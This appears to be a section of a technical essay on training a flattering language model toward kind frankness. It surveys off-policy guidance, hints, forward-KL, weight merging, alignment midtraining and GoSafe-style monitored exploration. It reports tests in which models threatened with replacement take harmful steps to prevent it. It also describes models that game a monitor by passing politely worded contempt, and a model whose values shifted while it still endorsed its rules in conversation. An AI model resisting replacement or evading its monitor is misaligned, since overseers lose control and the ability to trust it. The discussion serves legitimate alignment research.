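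Outside examples, such as human-written ones, supply a rare response every time, so training doesn't have to wait for the model to sample it. In the model of Yao and colleagues, sampling a rewarded response raises its internal score by the learning rate × its advantage × (1 − its probability). A rare response therefore gets almost the largest possible increase when it appears. If the learning rate and advantage are both 1, a one-in-a-million response gains about 1 each time the model samples it, but only about a millionth per sample on average.

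The usual RLHF penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which rules out any response that the reference model never gives. Reverse KL weights the log ratios by the new policy's probabilities, while forward KL weights them by the other distribution's. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the example writers' distribution to the model's. If the writers include a response the model would never give, this divergence is infinite until the model gives that response some probability.

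Forward KL can also replace the usual penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give the best policy as

new probability = β × reference probability / (λ − reward),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy shows the earlier one-in-a-million behaviour 90% of the time, compared with 2.2% under reverse KL, and making the behaviour rarer barely changes the 90%. In exchange, the model can never stop flattering completely, because forward KL is infinite if the policy drops a response that the reference model gives. The search is no shorter either. As Zhao and colleagues note, data recorded from the reference model contain nothing about responses it never gives.

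Some methods add outside solutions to reinforcement learning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each problem, LUFFY adds one solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to seven attempts by the model being trained. If only the outside solution is correct, the average reward is 1/8 and that solution has an advantage of 7/8. If all eight are correct, its advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates outside solutions mainly on problems where its own attempts fail.

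The first version mostly taught the model tokens that were already likely, because each token's update was still multiplied by the model's probability for that token. Yan and colleagues changed the weighting so that a token with a probability of 1% gets an update about eight times as large as before. The table shows average scores for a mathematics model with 7 billion weights.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects |
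|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

On tasks outside mathematics, imitation alone left the model about ten points behind reinforcement learning, which Yan and colleagues attribute to "superficial and rigid imitation". LUFFY avoided this shortfall. It also steadily raised Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a set of hard problems where the reward from ordinary reinforcement learning fell to zero. But LUFFY's training reward dipped early, while the model adjusted to the outside solutions, so its intermediate policies were temporarily worse.

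In *RL-PLUS*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to correct steps to which the model assigns low probability. Their method scored 5.2 points higher on mathematics than supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and its pass@k stayed above the starting model's. They note that models trained in those two stages often forget what they learned from the fine-tuning examples once reinforcement learning begins.

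Hints let a model use human solutions without being trained to imitate them. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model with 4 billion weights had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model just enough of the opening of a human solution for it to succeed at least once, and trained it only on its own continuations. The training used equal numbers of problems with and without hints.

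Without hints, the model then solved 15.5% of these hard problems on a single attempt and 42.5% within 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 13.6% and 32.9%. Imitating the full human solutions reached only 2.0% and 12.4%, and lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%. The untrained model solved 0.57% of the hard problems on a fresh attempt, so it could already solve them occasionally.

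The benefit of hints depended on the model restating the hint in its own words. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating anything, it did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them.

For the flatterer, a hint could be an opening such as "I can see the work in this, and one problem worries me." Suppose this raises the rate of kind, frank assessments from one in a million to one in 20. A group of 16 responses would then have a 56% chance of containing at least one. Like staged rewards, the hint gives training something to reinforce, but developers would still have to check that the model stays frank without the hint.

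### Jumping to a blend of weights

Blending the weights of two trained models produces a new model in one calculation. Developers don't need a gradient that leads to the new model, and it is the only one they need to run. This avoids the problem of training stalling or taking a bad route between the two models.

In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) blended models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. The table shows average accuracy on five math tests for two pairs of models, and how often the first pair's blends answered in the long-reasoning style.

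| Share of the reasoning model | Qwen3-4B pair | Long-reasoning answers | Qwen 7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 34.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 57.6% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% |

In the first pair, the 0.7 blend beat both original models and used 27% fewer tokens than the reasoning model. No blend in the second pair beat the reasoning model. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly in the first pair, but the answers' style switched almost completely between the 0.3 and 0.7 blends. A tone such as contempt could change just as abruptly, so developers can't infer how a blend will behave from tests of neighbouring blends.

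Evidence on safety after merging is mixed. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-trained models with its pretrained version. Safety on a test of toxic text fell towards the pretrained level, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model. Its measurements fit that claim, but averaging weights does not guarantee it.

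Merging two models can also lose one of their behaviours. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports that when a model trained to refuse was merged with a classifier, the merged model still refused but lost most of its ability to classify. Training for refusal had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as training for classification. If developers merged a model trained for frankness with one trained for kindness, the result could likewise lose whichever behaviour had changed the weights less. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that including a misaligned model in a merge can compromise safety.

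Merging only some layers can work better. *SafeMERGE* (2025) does this to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. After merging, a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics was more accurate than before and less harmful than the original instruction-trained model.

Extrapolation requires only a direction of change, whereas blending requires a frank model that somebody has already trained. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Zheng and colleagues that moves an aligned model further in the direction of its recent improvement, which can speed up alignment. However, if a short training run made the flatterer slightly franker and slightly colder, going further in the same direction could make it even franker and colder.

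### A different starting model

Developers can also change what the model learns before alignment training begins. If this raised the starting rate of frankness from one in a million to one in a hundred, the search would need 10,000 times fewer samples, and complete frankness would take 9.2 fewer nats.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that face high-stakes choices and act well. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which they had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

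Most of the difference remained after the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

These effects are large for such a simple change, but the tests had only two options, so the ordinary model was close to guessing. The fall from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold, but making a behaviour common when it appears once in a million responses would take a far larger shift. Tice and colleagues could also train each version only once, and they found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

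Midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, makes the same approach practical for existing models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss and explain the rules they should follow, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that demonstrate those rules. In the test, each model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and had chances to prevent this by harmful means. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but no midtraining, the rates were 48% and 14% respectively. With much more of that reasoning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, so the advantage may shrink in models that get extensive reasoning training.

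In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got worse results from a harder test, in which models chose crews for trading ships either by a charter of rules or by lowest cost. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens that included text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured low cost reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation as readily as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

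Midtraining on the charter raised how often GLM-4.5-Air followed two rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, from 19% to 53%. For a smaller model, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of those rules from the midtraining text. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that some effects persist through reinforcement learning.

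Li and colleagues' fine-tuning data agreed with their documents, which probably explains much of the difference. The flatterer's developers could not count on such agreement, because people often prefer praise. If 2% of their later examples reward flattery where frankness was called for, documents about honest advisers might have little lasting effect. Lu and colleagues' models kept more refusals after a final stretch of safety text, which suggests that the choice of text matters too.

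### An untested policy with a backup ready

SafeOpt, the safe exploration algorithm, never leaves the region connected to its starting settings. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extended it to find safe regions separate from that one. GoSafe tracks the machine's state as well as the controller's settings, because an untested controller can do no damage if a trusted one takes over while the machine can still recover.

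GoSafe first explores the known safe settings as SafeOpt does. Next, it starts the machine from different positions and speeds to learn which states a backup controller can keep it safe from. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range and switches to the backup if the machine reaches the edge of the states known to be recoverable. An interrupted trial might have turned out well, so GoSafe may repeat it after learning that more states are recoverable.

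Baumann and colleagues proved that, with high probability, GoSafe never breaks a safety limit. It also finds the best settings overall, if those settings keep the machine within the recoverable states. Their proof assumes that small changes in settings or state have limited effects.

One experiment tested GoSafe on a pendulum that a rotating arm has to keep upright, tuning two settings. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe began the wider search. The backup interrupted most of the trials in that search, but GoSafe still found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. Avoiding failures took many extra trials, since a method that tolerates them found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

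A language model would need a trusted model as the backup, a monitor that recognizes trouble in time, and a way to stop or undo what the untested policy has started. This is easier for plain text than for a pendulum, because the software can hold back a whole response until the monitor has checked it and send the backup's response instead if necessary. But if an agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, the backup can't undo it.

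The analogy fails in other ways too. A pendulum's state consists of a few measured numbers, while the harm from a response depends on the reader's circumstances, which the monitor cannot observe. One changed word can turn criticism into an insult, so a safe response is little evidence that similar ones are safe. A language model also has billions of weights, too many for GoSafe's kind of search over settings.

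Unlike the pendulum, a language model can also adapt to the monitor. If developers give interrupted responses a low reward, as GoSafe does, training favours whatever the monitor lets through, which could be kindness or politely worded contempt. Developers would need a second check that isn't used in the reward.

### The four methods on the flatterer

The earlier example with contempt is a useful test. The model starts with 99% flattery, 1% contempt and, once in a million responses, a kind and frank answer. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so graders mistakenly prefer contempt to flattery. The developers allow at most 1% of responses to be contemptuous.

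| Approach | Highest rate of contempt |
|---|---|
| Reward training from the original model | 83% |
| Imitation, one score for each kind of response | 37% |
| Imitation, a separate score for each of many rare responses | about 1% |
| Reward training after the starting rate of kind frankness rises to 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| Reward training behind a monitor that catches 99% of contempt | 83% of drafts, 0.8% of responses sent |

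These figures come from the simple formulas and assume exact updates. The last row also assumes that a harmless reply replaces every response caught. The imitation rows differ because supervised fine-tuning lowers each undemonstrated response's score in proportion to its probability. If all flattery shares one score, that score falls quickly, and contempt gains much of the lost probability before kind frankness becomes common. If flattery consists of thousands of wordings with separate scores, each score hardly moves and contempt stays near 1%. A real model shares some weights between wordings, so it can still pass through a hostile stage even when every training example is perfectly kind.

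The table has no row for merging because no formula predicts how a merged model will behave. Merging would suit developers who already have a frank, kind model trained from the same pretrained model, since they would need to run and test only a few blends. Developers without such a model would have to use one of the other methods first.

A better starting model helps but does not meet the standard on its own. With this faulty reward, contempt would still rise at first unless the average reward started at 1 or more, which would require about half of all responses to be kind and frank. The monitor meets the standard in the table, but if it caught only 90% of contempt, 8% of the responses sent would be contemptuous.

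I would start with imitation, because supervised fine-tuning never has to sample from the intermediate policies. Even if the model would respond with contempt 37% of the time at some point in training, no founder would read those responses unless the developers ran the model at that point. The developers could continue fine-tuning until more than half the responses in private tests were kind and frank, and switch to reward training only if fewer than 1% were contemptuous. The average reward would then exceed 1, so by the reset formula further reward training would lower contempt at every step, even with the graders' mistake.
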